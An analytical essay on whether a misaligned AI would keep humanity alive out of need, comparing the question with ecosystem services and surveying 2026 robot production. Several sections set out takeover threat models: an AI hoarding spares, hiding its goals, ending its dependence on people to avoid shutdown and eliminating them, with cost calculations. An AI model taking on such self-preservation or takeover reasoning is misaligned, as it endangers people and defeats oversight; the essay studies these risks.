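# Would an AI's instrumental need for humans survive its ability to replace them?

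## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Some people who think about the risks of advanced AI believe that a powerful AI would keep humanity alive even if it cared nothing for people, because it would need them. Computers need electricity and wear out, and people run the power stations and build the replacement parts. But an AI might one day get power and parts without people, and it is unclear how much protection, if any, they would then have.

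The argument dates back at least to 13 June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines and concluded that they would one day rule the world. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to spare humans and probably treat them kindly, since they would depend on people as people depend on their livestock. Humans would fuel and repair the machines, reuse their scrap and, above all, build new ones, a job Butler said would always stay in human hands. If mankind died out, he argued, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if every animal in the country died and foreign trade stopped on the same day.

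A few lines later, he partly retracted this. He wrote that machines depend entirely on man for the continuance of their species "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed" in some way that was still hard to conceive. He granted that this might happen, because people wanted it to and machines were already helping to make machines. So Butler himself put a limit on the dependence. He expected human engineers to end it, and he advised destroying every machine immediately.

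Butler returned to the idea in *The Machines*, a part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). There, complacent people take the comforting view that there is no cause for anxiety so long as man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". The fictional author who reports their opinion rejects it with horror, and his treatise leads his country to smash its machinery. It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. In May 1872 he wrote to Charles Darwin that the theory of machines supplanting humanity was "obviously absurd" and that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". His work is therefore useful for understanding how the argument is structured, but not as an authority on whether it is true.

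A century and a half later, the argument still had few defenders in print. In 2012 Kaj Sotala was compiling a survey of responses to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. One heading, "They Will Need Us", was for the claim that AI is no great danger because it will always need something that humans have. Under it he had listed Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can do everything a human mind can. Sotala publicly asked for more arguments that destroying humanity would deprive an AI of something essentially irreplaceable. He already had enough sources for the economic argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them.

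Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser later opened a draft of the survey to a week of public comment. The published version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), has no "They Will Need Us" heading among its proposals for society, but it does answer the argument from trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that an AI keeping people for trade must lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner.

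People still make this claim. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* updates Butler's argument, saying that AIs would lose their electricity once humans were gone, so only a suicidal AI would kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would very probably wipe out humanity. The book also addresses the hope that humans will stay valuable to AI. Their short reply, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, is that being useful is not enough. People would have to be the *best* way for the AI to get something it wants, and for almost anything it might want, they are not. Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different times. One considers what would happen if people vanished now, and the other considers an AI that has had time to build alternatives.

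### The terms

An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from what its makers and other people want. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, similarly describes goals that "conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". Misalignment comes in degrees, and the most extreme case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is a model with a durable objective that is fundamentally incompatible with human safety or control. According to CSIS, studies have shown models taking harmful actions but have not demonstrated such objectives in deployed models. The argument from need concerns an AI that wants something else and does not value human survival for its own sake, even if it does not hate people. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that such indifference could be enough to threaten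 human existence.

We have a *final* reason to keep something if we value it for itself, and an *instrumental* reason if it serves some other goal. A shepherd has an instrumental reason to feed his dog while it can herd sheep. If he still feeds it when it is too old and lame to herd, he has a final reason too. An AI that is indifferent to people can have only instrumental reasons to keep them.

*Dependence* means that one party cannot reach its goals without what another supplies, or can reach them only with more difficulty. This covers both a diver who needs his air hose and a commuter who would rather not walk, and it matters a good deal which of them an AI would resemble. A *substitute* is another way of getting the same result, whether or not it copies the original, as a tractor does the work of an ox without looking or working like one. Evidence that human hands or judgment are hard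 to imitate therefore does not show that an AI would need them, because it might reorganise the work to do without them.

*Upkeep* is the land, energy and effort that the dependent party gives up, and the risk it accepts, to keep its supplier in existence. If an AI depended on humans, their upkeep would include farmland, breathable air and a tolerable climate, along with the risk that people might shut the AI down or build a rival to it.

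Something also has *option value* if it is worth keeping because it may be needed later and could not be recovered. Xander Balwit, in an essay on the value of nature for The Latecomer, gives the example of a civilisation that collapses, loses its chemical fertilisers and has to go back to using bird droppings. The droppings may be worth little before the collapse, but people might later be glad that the bird colonies were left alone.

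### Why nature makes a test

Nobody has yet observed a powerful AI deciding whether it still needs people, but people have often had to decide whether they still need what nature supplies. Economists and ecologists use *ecosystem services* to mean the benefits people get from living nature, such as pollination, clean water and pest control, and *natural capital* to mean the stock of forests, soils, waters and species that yields them. Balwit cites a well-known and much disputed 1997 estimate by Robert Costanza and colleagues that the biosphere's services were worth between $16 trillion and $54 trillion a year.

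People mostly do not care about such a service for its own sake. Residents of a town want clean water, but few mind whether a marsh or a treatment plant cleans it. People have also repeatedly become able to get the service another way, so there are completed cases to study.

According to *Market-Based Incentives for the Conservation of Ecosystem Services in Agricultural Landscapes* (2014), the ecosystem services framework took shape in the 1970s and 1980s largely because appeals to nature's intrinsic value had failed to protect it. Conservationists appealed to self-interest instead, as people do when they hope an indifferent AI will find humanity useful. R. David Simpson, who has worked as an environmental economist for a quarter of a century, writes in *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* (2018), an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, that these appeals to self-interest "don't seem to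 have accomplished much so far". Balwit thinks they may no longer apply at all if laboratories come to synthesise all medicines and machines come to spread pollen, and asks how people would want AIs to value them once they are no longer useful.

The comparison with nature is imperfect, and most of the differences suggest that humans would fare worse than nature has. People love nature as well as use it, so a forest that is no longer useful may survive because of hikers and the laws they voted for. An indifferent AI would have no such attachment to humans. People also cannot leave the biosphere, and they have never had a replacement for air, soil and climate all together, whereas machines do not eat or breathe. People did not design the biosphere, so they must learn how one of its services works before they can replace it, but humans invented industrial jobs, and many of these have manuals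 and training courses.

Other differences are harder to assess. Many separate owners often wreck a natural service that all of them need, since each bears only a small part of the loss. A single AI in control of everything would bear the whole loss and might take more care. Humans, unlike a marsh, can also bargain, go on strike, hide what they know and fight back. These powers make people harder to remove but also riskier to keep, because they could commit sabotage. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strong the AI already is.

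### Four things that "preserve" can mean

People who say that an AI would preserve humanity may have any of four outcomes in mind:

- Some humans survive, perhaps a few thousand in a reserve.
- Humanity survives in large numbers.
- People live well.
- People keep power over their own future.

Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it could do serious damage to human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and existential only if it threatens extinction. An AI that killed nearly everyone but kept a breeding population would have caused an unprecedented catastrophe and still "preserved" the species. One contributor to *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) lists humanity's loss of power separately from extinction and thinks both could happen either quickly or gradually.

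Large numbers do not guarantee good lives. Balwit observes that usefulness to humans has brought animals on factory farms into a life of suffering. Butler, who thought in 1863 that eating meat had added to animals' happiness, foresaw a gentler future for humans, in which they would be numerous, well fed and better off than before but have no say in anything.

An agent with only an instrumental reason to keep its supplier will also keep it in whatever form takes the fewest resources, which may not be the form the supplier would choose. Simpson describes a California almond grower, the Wonderful Company, that had been renting about 80,000 honeybee colonies a year for $10 million and tried replacing them with a native species, the blue orchard bee. The company weeded eight hectares, planted them with the flowers the bees prefer, covered them with netting, controlled the mice and toads that eat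 bees, and began breeding a strain that would not stray. The bees benefited in a sense from being needed, but they no longer lived in the wild. Simpson doubts that this counts as setting aside natural habitat and suggests that it looks more like a new kind of livestock farming.

### The test

Whether a need protects its supplier comes down to a comparison. Suppose that a supplier's service is worth *V* a year to the party that depends on it, and that upkeep costs *U*. The best substitute gives a service worth *W* and costs *C*, including the cost of switching over. The dependent party then has an instrumental reason to keep the supplier only if

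*V* − *U* > *W* − *C*.

Option value belongs in *V*. Human resistance to removal would raise *C*, and the ongoing risk of sabotage would raise *U*. The supplier's performance is only one of the four terms, so a supplier can work as well as ever and still lose its protection if the substitute becomes cheaper.

The comparison also has to be made for each additional unit of the supplier, as Simpson's example of almond orchards shows. Land in California's almond districts can sell for $25,000 an acre or more, while hired honeybees cost a farmer about $450 a year per acre of trees. Some biologists have urged farmers to set land aside for wild bees instead. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, an acre of habitat costs the farmer $1,250 a year in lost return, so it is worth keeping only if its bees can pollinate about three acres of almonds. If they could pollinate a hundred acres, the farmer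 would keep the habitat, but only one acre of it for every hundred acres of trees. Simpson concludes that where a natural service is worth its cost, this is probably because it does not take much land. Similarly, an AI that needed ten thousand technicians would have a reason to keep them and whoever was required to feed and train them, which is far fewer than eight billion people.

A need can end without a substitute. The blog post *The value of nature* (2006) quotes a case that the ecologist Douglas McCauley described in the journal *Nature*. Wild bees from two patches of forest gave a neighbouring coffee farm, Finca Santa Fe, pollination worth about $60,000 a year, and people hailed this as proof that conservation pays. Shortly afterwards the farm cleared its coffee, probably because prices had slumped. It then had no use for the bees' pollination, although nobody had found a better pollinator.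 An AI could likewise stop needing people if its projects changed.

### Reasons that do not rest on need

If the comparison goes against humanity, the AI has lost one reason to keep people, but it would not necessarily kill them. It might be just kind enough to leave people a small share of resources that it would hardly miss. It might keep a rule against killing that it learned in training. It might respect the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for a legal order that both humans and AIs have an interest in upholding. Under it, people could live on their property much as pensioners do, without being robbed merely because they no longer work. Or people might be so little trouble that the AI never gets round to removing them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, accept that survival is possible, but they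 think it far less likely than extinction and doubt that it would be an especially good outcome.

Conservationists have faced a similar choice of arguments. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, says there may be many good reasons to conserve an ecosystem besides its economic value, and warns that a valuation later found to be false may discredit the wider effort. *Payment for Ecosystem Services and the Challenge of Saving Nature* (2009) recommends using several arguments rather than one because they are likely to be more resilient. The case for preserving humanity may also be more resilient with several arguments, but kindness, rules and law would each need their own evidence, and an AI's need for power-station crews does not provide it.

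## Reasons an AI might have to keep people alive

People have suggested five main reasons why an indifferent AI might spare humanity. It would need workers to keep its machines running. It would do better living alongside people than fighting them. It would find people interesting. It might want them as a backup in case its own machines failed, or as advisers who think differently from it. All five are instrumental, so the question is whether each would still hold if the AI had a substitute for people.

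### Upkeep

In a 2023 blog post, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, responded to a remark by Yudkowsky. He had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts accepts that people could lose this way but doubts that the AI would win. Its argument has four premises:

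1. Computers need electricity and spare parts, and people currently supply both. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years.
2. Much of the knowledge required to make new chips exists only in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.
3. An AI could not be confident of doing all this work itself unless it had practised.
4. People would notice it practising.

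An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone could also destroy the AI and would be a poor way to gain lasting power.

The post then answers four objections. First, the AI might work out the necessary skills by itself. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but says it would be betting its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would not remove the risk, since most people have such hands and still find particular trades hard to learn. Second, the AI could practise first. AI Impacts thinks people would find it much easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. Third, the AI could enslave or persuade skilled workers until it had learned what they know. But it would have to win over people scattered around the world, which is harder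 than winning over a small, hand-picked group. Fourth, the AI might not care whether it survived. But an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power.

One reader complained that the post never seriously tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways to make it easier. Readers of a similar essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, proposed a few. An AI could store extra copies of its data and switch off many of its disk drives to keep as spares. Chips are the hardest parts to make, but fans, capacitors and spinning disks usually fail first, so a stock of spares might keep a data centre running for a decade while the AI built its own industry.

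The essay was an entry for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. Its writer, who had worked on hardware for Google's data centres, thought 5 percent more realistic, partly because most people have no idea how often computers break. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had called an earlier version a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". The writer conceded that this might well happen, but hoped that people would merge with machines over a century or so and keep the main features of humanity. A commenter asked why the AI would choose improved humans over robots that did what it wanted.

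Ngo's distinction severely limits the upkeep argument. The argument gives an AI a reason to build replacements for humans before it harms anyone, and an AI that expects to pursue its goals for thousands of years loses little by waiting a few decades. Humans would lose this protection once there was what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines this as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without human labour.

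The premise that people would notice the practice also looks weak, because companies automate factories and power stations for profit. If they continue, human engineers will do much of the practising for the AI, in public and with good intentions. AI Impacts considers it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to demonstrate that it could recreate itself, but nobody would have to ask if hundreds of firms each automated one step.

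### Living alongside people

A more optimistic argument, drawn from biology and game theory, is that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam among their young, which would make easy prey. Zoologists' leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could exterminate bees but benefit from their pollination. People and jellyfish occasionally injure each other but mostly keep apart, and most people ignore plankton.

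The argument's second premise is that greater ability does not make extermination more likely. An AI clever enough to wipe people out would also be clever enough to stay out of their way, or to find work for them that nobody had thought of. People might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them, and an AI could easily explain a job to us. It could also keep people in case they proved useful later. According to this view, coexistence is therefore the most likely outcome, even if the AI is misaligned.

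Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept that species often cooperate and that a predator needs its prey to survive as a species. But they point out that many species have died out because neither protected them. They think invasive species may be a better comparison, since companies design AI to do what people do, while a predator and its prey live in different ways. Jellyfish and plankton benefit from living where few people want to build. Even those who expect coexistence admit that people have destroyed many rainforest species without intending any harm.

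Bengio and colleagues also think that cooperation depends on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace if each knows that an attack would mean its own destruction. The peace becomes much less secure if one of them finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty.

The claim about ability is also incomplete. More ability makes both extermination and cooperation easier, but it also makes it easier to manage without a partner. If geladas could build fences and set rodent traps for the wolves, they would have less reason to let wolves near their young. Cooperation based on need should therefore weaken as an AI becomes more capable. Avoidance and indifference do not depend on need, so they might last longer, but only while the AI has no use for the land and energy that people rely on.

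### Curiosity

Elon Musk has hoped that an AI would spare people because they are interesting. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted its models to be "maximally curious" and to seek the truth. Fortune (2023) quotes his view that such an AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". According to CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, he thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

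A more specific reason to keep people alive is that an AI might one day meet other intelligent species, and humans are its only example of how such a species evolves. The open letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people could also act as the AI's ambassadors. Aliens who had been watching Earth might be able to tell the original humans from copies made after an extinction, and might trust the AI less if it had only copies.

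An AI that was curious about people could learn some of what it wanted to know from records. Once it had their books, their DNA sequences and perhaps scans of their brains, it would not need the people themselves for this purpose. To see what people would do next, it would need living ones, or simulations good enough to stand in for them. But it would not need everyone, just as a scientist who studies fruit flies does not need every fruit fly. It might keep only a population large enough to study, under whatever conditions made the study easiest.

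By December 2026 Musk was not relying on an AI's curiosity alone to keep people alive. In an interview published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that humans may be only the "boot program" for digital superintelligence. A boot program starts a computer and then hands over control. He hoped that the superintelligence would look after people, and proposed giving AI the goal of maximising humanity's overall freedom of action, which would be a final rather than an instrumental reason to keep people. A few days later, Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reported that he had compared humanity's future to small groups of chimpanzees.

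### Useful, but not the best

Yudkowsky and Soares answer Musk in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for their book. They also answer the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI that liked simple explanations would love humans because humans are so good at simplifying. Musk and Schmidhuber each name something the AI might want, notice that people supply it, and conclude that the AI would want people.

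Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could find people useful and still have better means to its goals. Their example is an AI that loves symmetry. Humans have two matching sides and make a great many car wheels, so one could argue that it would treasure them. But it could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, or turn the material of human civilisation into factories that made symmetrical objects faster.

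Even if the AI's idea of symmetry were so odd that only humans satisfied it, the AI would not need the humans who are alive now. It could clone the most symmetrical person over and over, or engineer more symmetrical ones. It would also have no reason to let them walk about freely, since it could keep more of them by using fewer resources on each. Yudkowsky and Soares think these humans would probably end up in farms.

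Yudkowsky and Soares use hens as an example of what happens to a supplier that really is the best available. Hens are the most efficient source of eggs people have, and factory farms keep many of them in terrible conditions because this produces the most eggs for the money. Breeders have also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with birds that lay faster or put on more meat, some with breasts so large that they cannot walk. Cattle farmers who treat their animals less impersonally still decide which ones may mate. Farms that improve conditions do so because some people care about the hens themselves. People's need for farm animals also might not last. Several start-ups are trying to make beef without cattle, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be many fewer cows if people were better at rearranging atoms.

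Even an AI that wanted to conserve things might not keep people as they are. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people campaign for pandas while giant earwigs die out with little notice. Many people would also happily alter a parasite whose larvae eat their way out of a living animal, if only to make it anaesthetise its host. An AI might similarly object to some human states of mind and breed people who never felt lonely or had no music.

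The reply makes two claims. An AI's need for people would not give them good lives, and for almost any goal, people are not the best means anyway. The hens are strong evidence for the first claim. They are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people need them, yet that need has done nothing for their comfort. Misery doesn't stop a hen from laying good eggs, but it may lead an engineer to hide faults or stop having ideas. An AI that depended on skilled and willing work might therefore have to treat those workers well, at least until it could supervise them closely enough not to need their goodwill.

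Yudkowsky and Soares argue for part of the second claim and assume the rest. They give a reason to expect that something better than a human is possible for most purposes. People did not evolve to produce symmetry or truths about physics, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were the best possible device for either. They also cite some early evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human and an AI playing chess together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. These are narrow tasks that need no physical work, so they are weak evidence about running a chip factory.

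The argument that an AI would replace people rests on the assumption that it could build something better without using more resources than the improvement is worth. The argument's own examples show why this matters. A better way to make eggs may well be possible, but people have kept hens for thousands of years without finding one, and the replacement of cattle is still only a forecast. The assumption is reasonable for an AI that far surpasses people in every kind of engineering, but much less so for one that is only somewhat more capable than they are.

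The cost of switching, part of *C* in the earlier comparison, is another reason to keep humans, who already exist. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood* points out that they are general-purpose computers that repair and copy themselves, made of some of the most abundant materials in the universe. A superior machine might therefore not be worth building for a while. But an AI would bear the cost of switching only once. If the switch cost 1,000,000 units and saved 1,000 a year, recovering the cost would take a thousand years. No human company would accept that, but an AI with plans for the next million years might. "Almost never the most efficient" is therefore a plausible claim about the eventual outcome, but it doesn't specify when humans would be replaced.

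Yudkowsky and Soares add that there are far fewer scenarios in which an AI builds a flourishing human civilisation than scenarios in which it does something else. A count like this is a poor guide to probability unless the scenarios are about equally likely. Developers train an AI on human writing and try to make it helpful, so its goals are not picked at random and might include some real concern for people. But that concern would be a reason to keep people alive for their own sake, not because they are useful, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI which had it would be a different matter.

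### Backups and options

The argument that an AI could keep people as a backup is harder to dismiss on the grounds that machines would be more efficient, because a backup does not have to be the best option. Someone with a good torch may still keep candles in case the torch fails.

Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, said in an interview that keeping people would give machines a kind of backup system. If all the machines disappeared, he said, people would build their way up to a singularity again, because that is in their nature. He also thought it would be very hard to remove every dependence on people. He compared life to a program that consists mostly of calls to other programs, where deleting one piece can break something far away. That risk might lead an AI to go carefully and test each replacement, but it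 would no longer have this reason to keep people once the tests had succeeded.

Invented numbers can illustrate the backup argument. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI's civilisation collapses, and a 10 percent chance that surviving humans would then rebuild it. A recovery is worth 1,000,000 units to the AI, and keeping humans alive uses resources worth 500 units. The humans' expected value as a backup is 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, twice the value of those resources, so the AI should keep them alive.

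Now suppose the AI also builds a machine backup, perhaps a sealed factory full of dormant robots, with an 8 percent chance of rebuilding after a collapse, compared with humanity's 10 percent. Humans' added value as a backup is then only the chance that they succeed when the machines fail. If the two succeed or fail independently, that chance is 10 percent × 92 percent, or 9.2 percent. If humans succeed in every case where the machines do, and in only 2 more cases out of 100, it is 2 percent.

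| Situation | Extra chance of recovery from keeping humans | Value to the AI | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine backup | 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Machine backup, independent failures | 9.2% | 920 | 500 |
| Machine backup, mostly shared failures | 2% | 200 | 500 |

In the bottom row, the AI has no reason to keep people because they would mostly fail in the same disasters as the machines. They are still exactly as good at rebuilding as in the top row, and better at it than the machines. With these numbers, humans are worth keeping only if they add at least 5 percentage points. If failures were independent, the AI would need nine machine backups of this quality before humans were no longer worth keeping. Whether failures are independent therefore matters much more than how useful people are.

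People and machines may fail in different circumstances. A software flaw shared by every AI, or a solar storm that burned out electronics, might leave most people alive. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood* therefore recommends that an AI keep people as a hedge. But an AI could also make its backups different from one another. It could bury some, build others with older and tougher electronics, and perhaps even breed living workers. One of the essay's readers suggested that an AI might genetically engineer a creature much better at maintenance than humans are.

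The 10 percent may also be too high. The first AI gains nothing if the survivors rebuild civilisation and then create an AI with different goals, and after their experience with the first one they might choose not to build another. It could leave them a copy of itself, but then it would need them only to restore the power and run the copy, which a machine could do much more easily than rebuild civilisation. The AI might also keep only a few thousand people as a backup, although they would probably take much longer to rebuild an industrial economy.

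Miller and colleagues make a broader argument from option value. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more, and it might discover a use for humans that it cannot yet imagine. Bringing humans back could take more resources than keeping them alive. Miller and colleagues also argue that supporting humans for a few more centuries would use a negligible share of the AI's resources, so even a small chance of a future use might justify it.

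A reader of the letter replied in the role of an AI that wants nothing but squiggles. This AI said it would probably keep people in some form while it was unsure about them, since doing so takes few resources. But working out its strategy would be its top priority, and it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". This protection can therefore end even if nothing replaces people, because the AI may conclude as it learns more that it will never need them. Good records could also end it, because an AI that could recreate humans from stored DNA and brain scans with few resources could keep the option without keeping any people. Miller and colleagues come close to admitting this when they ask an AI that is determined to kill everyone to make sure first that it can bring them back.

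### Different minds

The argument from diversity of thought has much the same structure. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* is another open letter, addressed to an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its first argument for keeping people is that they may detect the AI's blind spots. Francis Heylighen, whose view Sotala and Yampolskiy report in their survey, goes further, arguing that a single intelligence will always lose to the distributed intelligence of a society. If both are right, an AI that killed everyone would make itself less intelligent.

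Sotala and Yampolskiy reply to Heylighen that the society of minds need not include any humans. AIs could spread across the world, copy themselves and communicate with one another until they made up most of the collective intelligence he describes. Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that even a superintelligence would benefit from varied advice, but they argue that it could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than humans do and use much less energy than humans.

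This conclusion may be too quick. An adviser is valuable for catching mistakes that everyone else misses, so even a poor adviser can be worth having if his own mistakes are of a different kind. The chess and medical results measure how well people and machines perform together on average, so they do not show whether a person might occasionally spot a disastrous error that every machine had missed. An AI that designs its own critics may also build the same blind spot into all of them, since it cannot deliberately correct for one it does not know about. Humans might not share that blind spot because they have a different origin.

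People could help an AI find its blind spots only if it could recognise good advice. The AI could also use other methods, such as varying its critics at random and testing their predictions against events. And it would need only a panel of human advisers, not the whole species. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer* asks the AI to upgrade human cognition as well as preserve it, which would probably improve the advice. But the more the AI redesigned its advisers, the more likely they would be to share its mistakes.

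### The incentive to end dependence

Depending on people would also give an AI a reason to develop substitutes for them, as well as use those already available, because people who run a power station can also switch it off. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would have to avoid being shut down. To guard against shutdown, it might be rational for the AI to end its dependence on humans and then prevent them from disabling it. In the extreme case, it could eliminate them.

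This risk is part of the upkeep cost, *U*, and it can outweigh the benefit of humans doing better work than robots. Suppose the AI's future is worth 1,000,000 units to it, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that people will cut off its power for good. Depending on them then loses it an expected 10,000 units a year. If human crews' work were worth 3,000 units a year more than robots' work, the AI would still gain by switching to robots, provided that switching used up less than the remaining 7,000 units a year. Similarly, a country that buys all its gas from a hostile neighbour may pay more to get it from elsewhere.

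Bengio and colleagues accept that people could make a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI that was useful to them but too weak to overpower them. They expect such a deal to last only until the AI could take over. If robots were not yet good enough, the AI could increase its power by paying people to do tasks, secretly influencing leaders or hacking infrastructure. It would also have reason to hide its goals, so people might see only good behaviour while it still needed them.

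All this assumes that the AI wants to preserve itself. Bengio and colleagues expect many AIs to have this goal, whether or not anyone intends it, because survival helps with almost any other aim. An AI that did not mind being shut down would lack this incentive, and one with only modest or short-term aims would have a weaker one. An AI that wanted to survive might still put off any attempt at independence for fear of being caught. But Bengio and colleagues note that if it knew its developers were about to replace it with a new version, it might act against people without being certain that its plan would work. Such an AI would have little to lose by taking the gamble that AI Impacts calls suicide.

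## How much AI depends on people now, and how soon that could end

Killing everyone would be suicide for an AI only while it needs people's work to survive. At the end of 2026, people still do a great deal of that work, throughout the industrial chain that keeps computers running.

The supply chain for AI starts in mines, where people dig up very pure quartz. Refineries turn the quartz into silicon, and other factories slice the silicon into wafers. Chip plants, or fabs, etch circuits onto the wafers with machines that a few specialised companies build. The chips go into data centres, which need constant power and cooling, and the power stations need fuel, inspections and spare parts. Ships, lorries and cables connect all these places. If one part of the chain fails and nobody repairs it, the others can operate only until their stocks run out.

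Machines already do much of the routine work, and people do an assortment of jobs around them. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives examples in his debate with Cotra in Asterisk. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot bolted to a factory floor may do 90 percent of a task, but a person still has to put the box of parts next to it. A self-driving lorry needs someone to unload it. Lee supposes that fabs have also automated most of their routine tasks but still need people because machines sometimes break down at night and only someone with very specific knowledge can fix them.

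This is a guess, and Lee says he does not know the chip industry well. Cotra has no figures either. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people, machines and power stations at each step. She would also like to know how automated TSMC's factories are. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so losing its factories would harm an AI more than losing most other parts of the chain.

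### Robots in 2026

Better figures exist for humanoid robots. Lee calls these robots a "canary in the coal mine" because a specialised machine usually needs a person working beside it, and only a robot that could replace that person would remove the last human from the job.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Nobody knows the exact number, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives a rival count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in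 the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 54,000, more than three times Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025.

Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps an AI running. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year, more than 60 percent of the robots went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and another 19 percent to guiding visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, which comes to about 4,000 robots in six months. By comparison, factories buy about 570,000 ordinary robot arms a year. Denain and Rivière think most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work and that buyers mostly want them for research or marketing, so they distrust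 the six-month doubling time as a guide to the future.

Some humanoid robots have started industrial jobs. Robots from the Chinese company Agibot work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and in March 2026 a robot from its rival Galbot passed an acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL. If trials succeed, the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In August, people were still faster than the robots at factory work, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

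Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds the robots back. Lee blames their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where a robot has to grip firmly enough to hold the cloth without distorting it. Cotra thinks the robots' brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars.

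Some recent evidence favours Cotra. The Californian company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model that had not trained on Figure's data about human behaviour. The improvement came from better training rather than better hands. Denain and Rivière add that another company, Physical Intelligence, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But robots that fail 44 percent of trials on household chores are still far from being able to repair a power station unsupervised.

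Even after robots could do most manual work, factories would still have to make them. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which such robots create enormous demand at the end of 2027. Building the new factories would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and today's suppliers make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand, and that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, with 5 to 10 million plausible.

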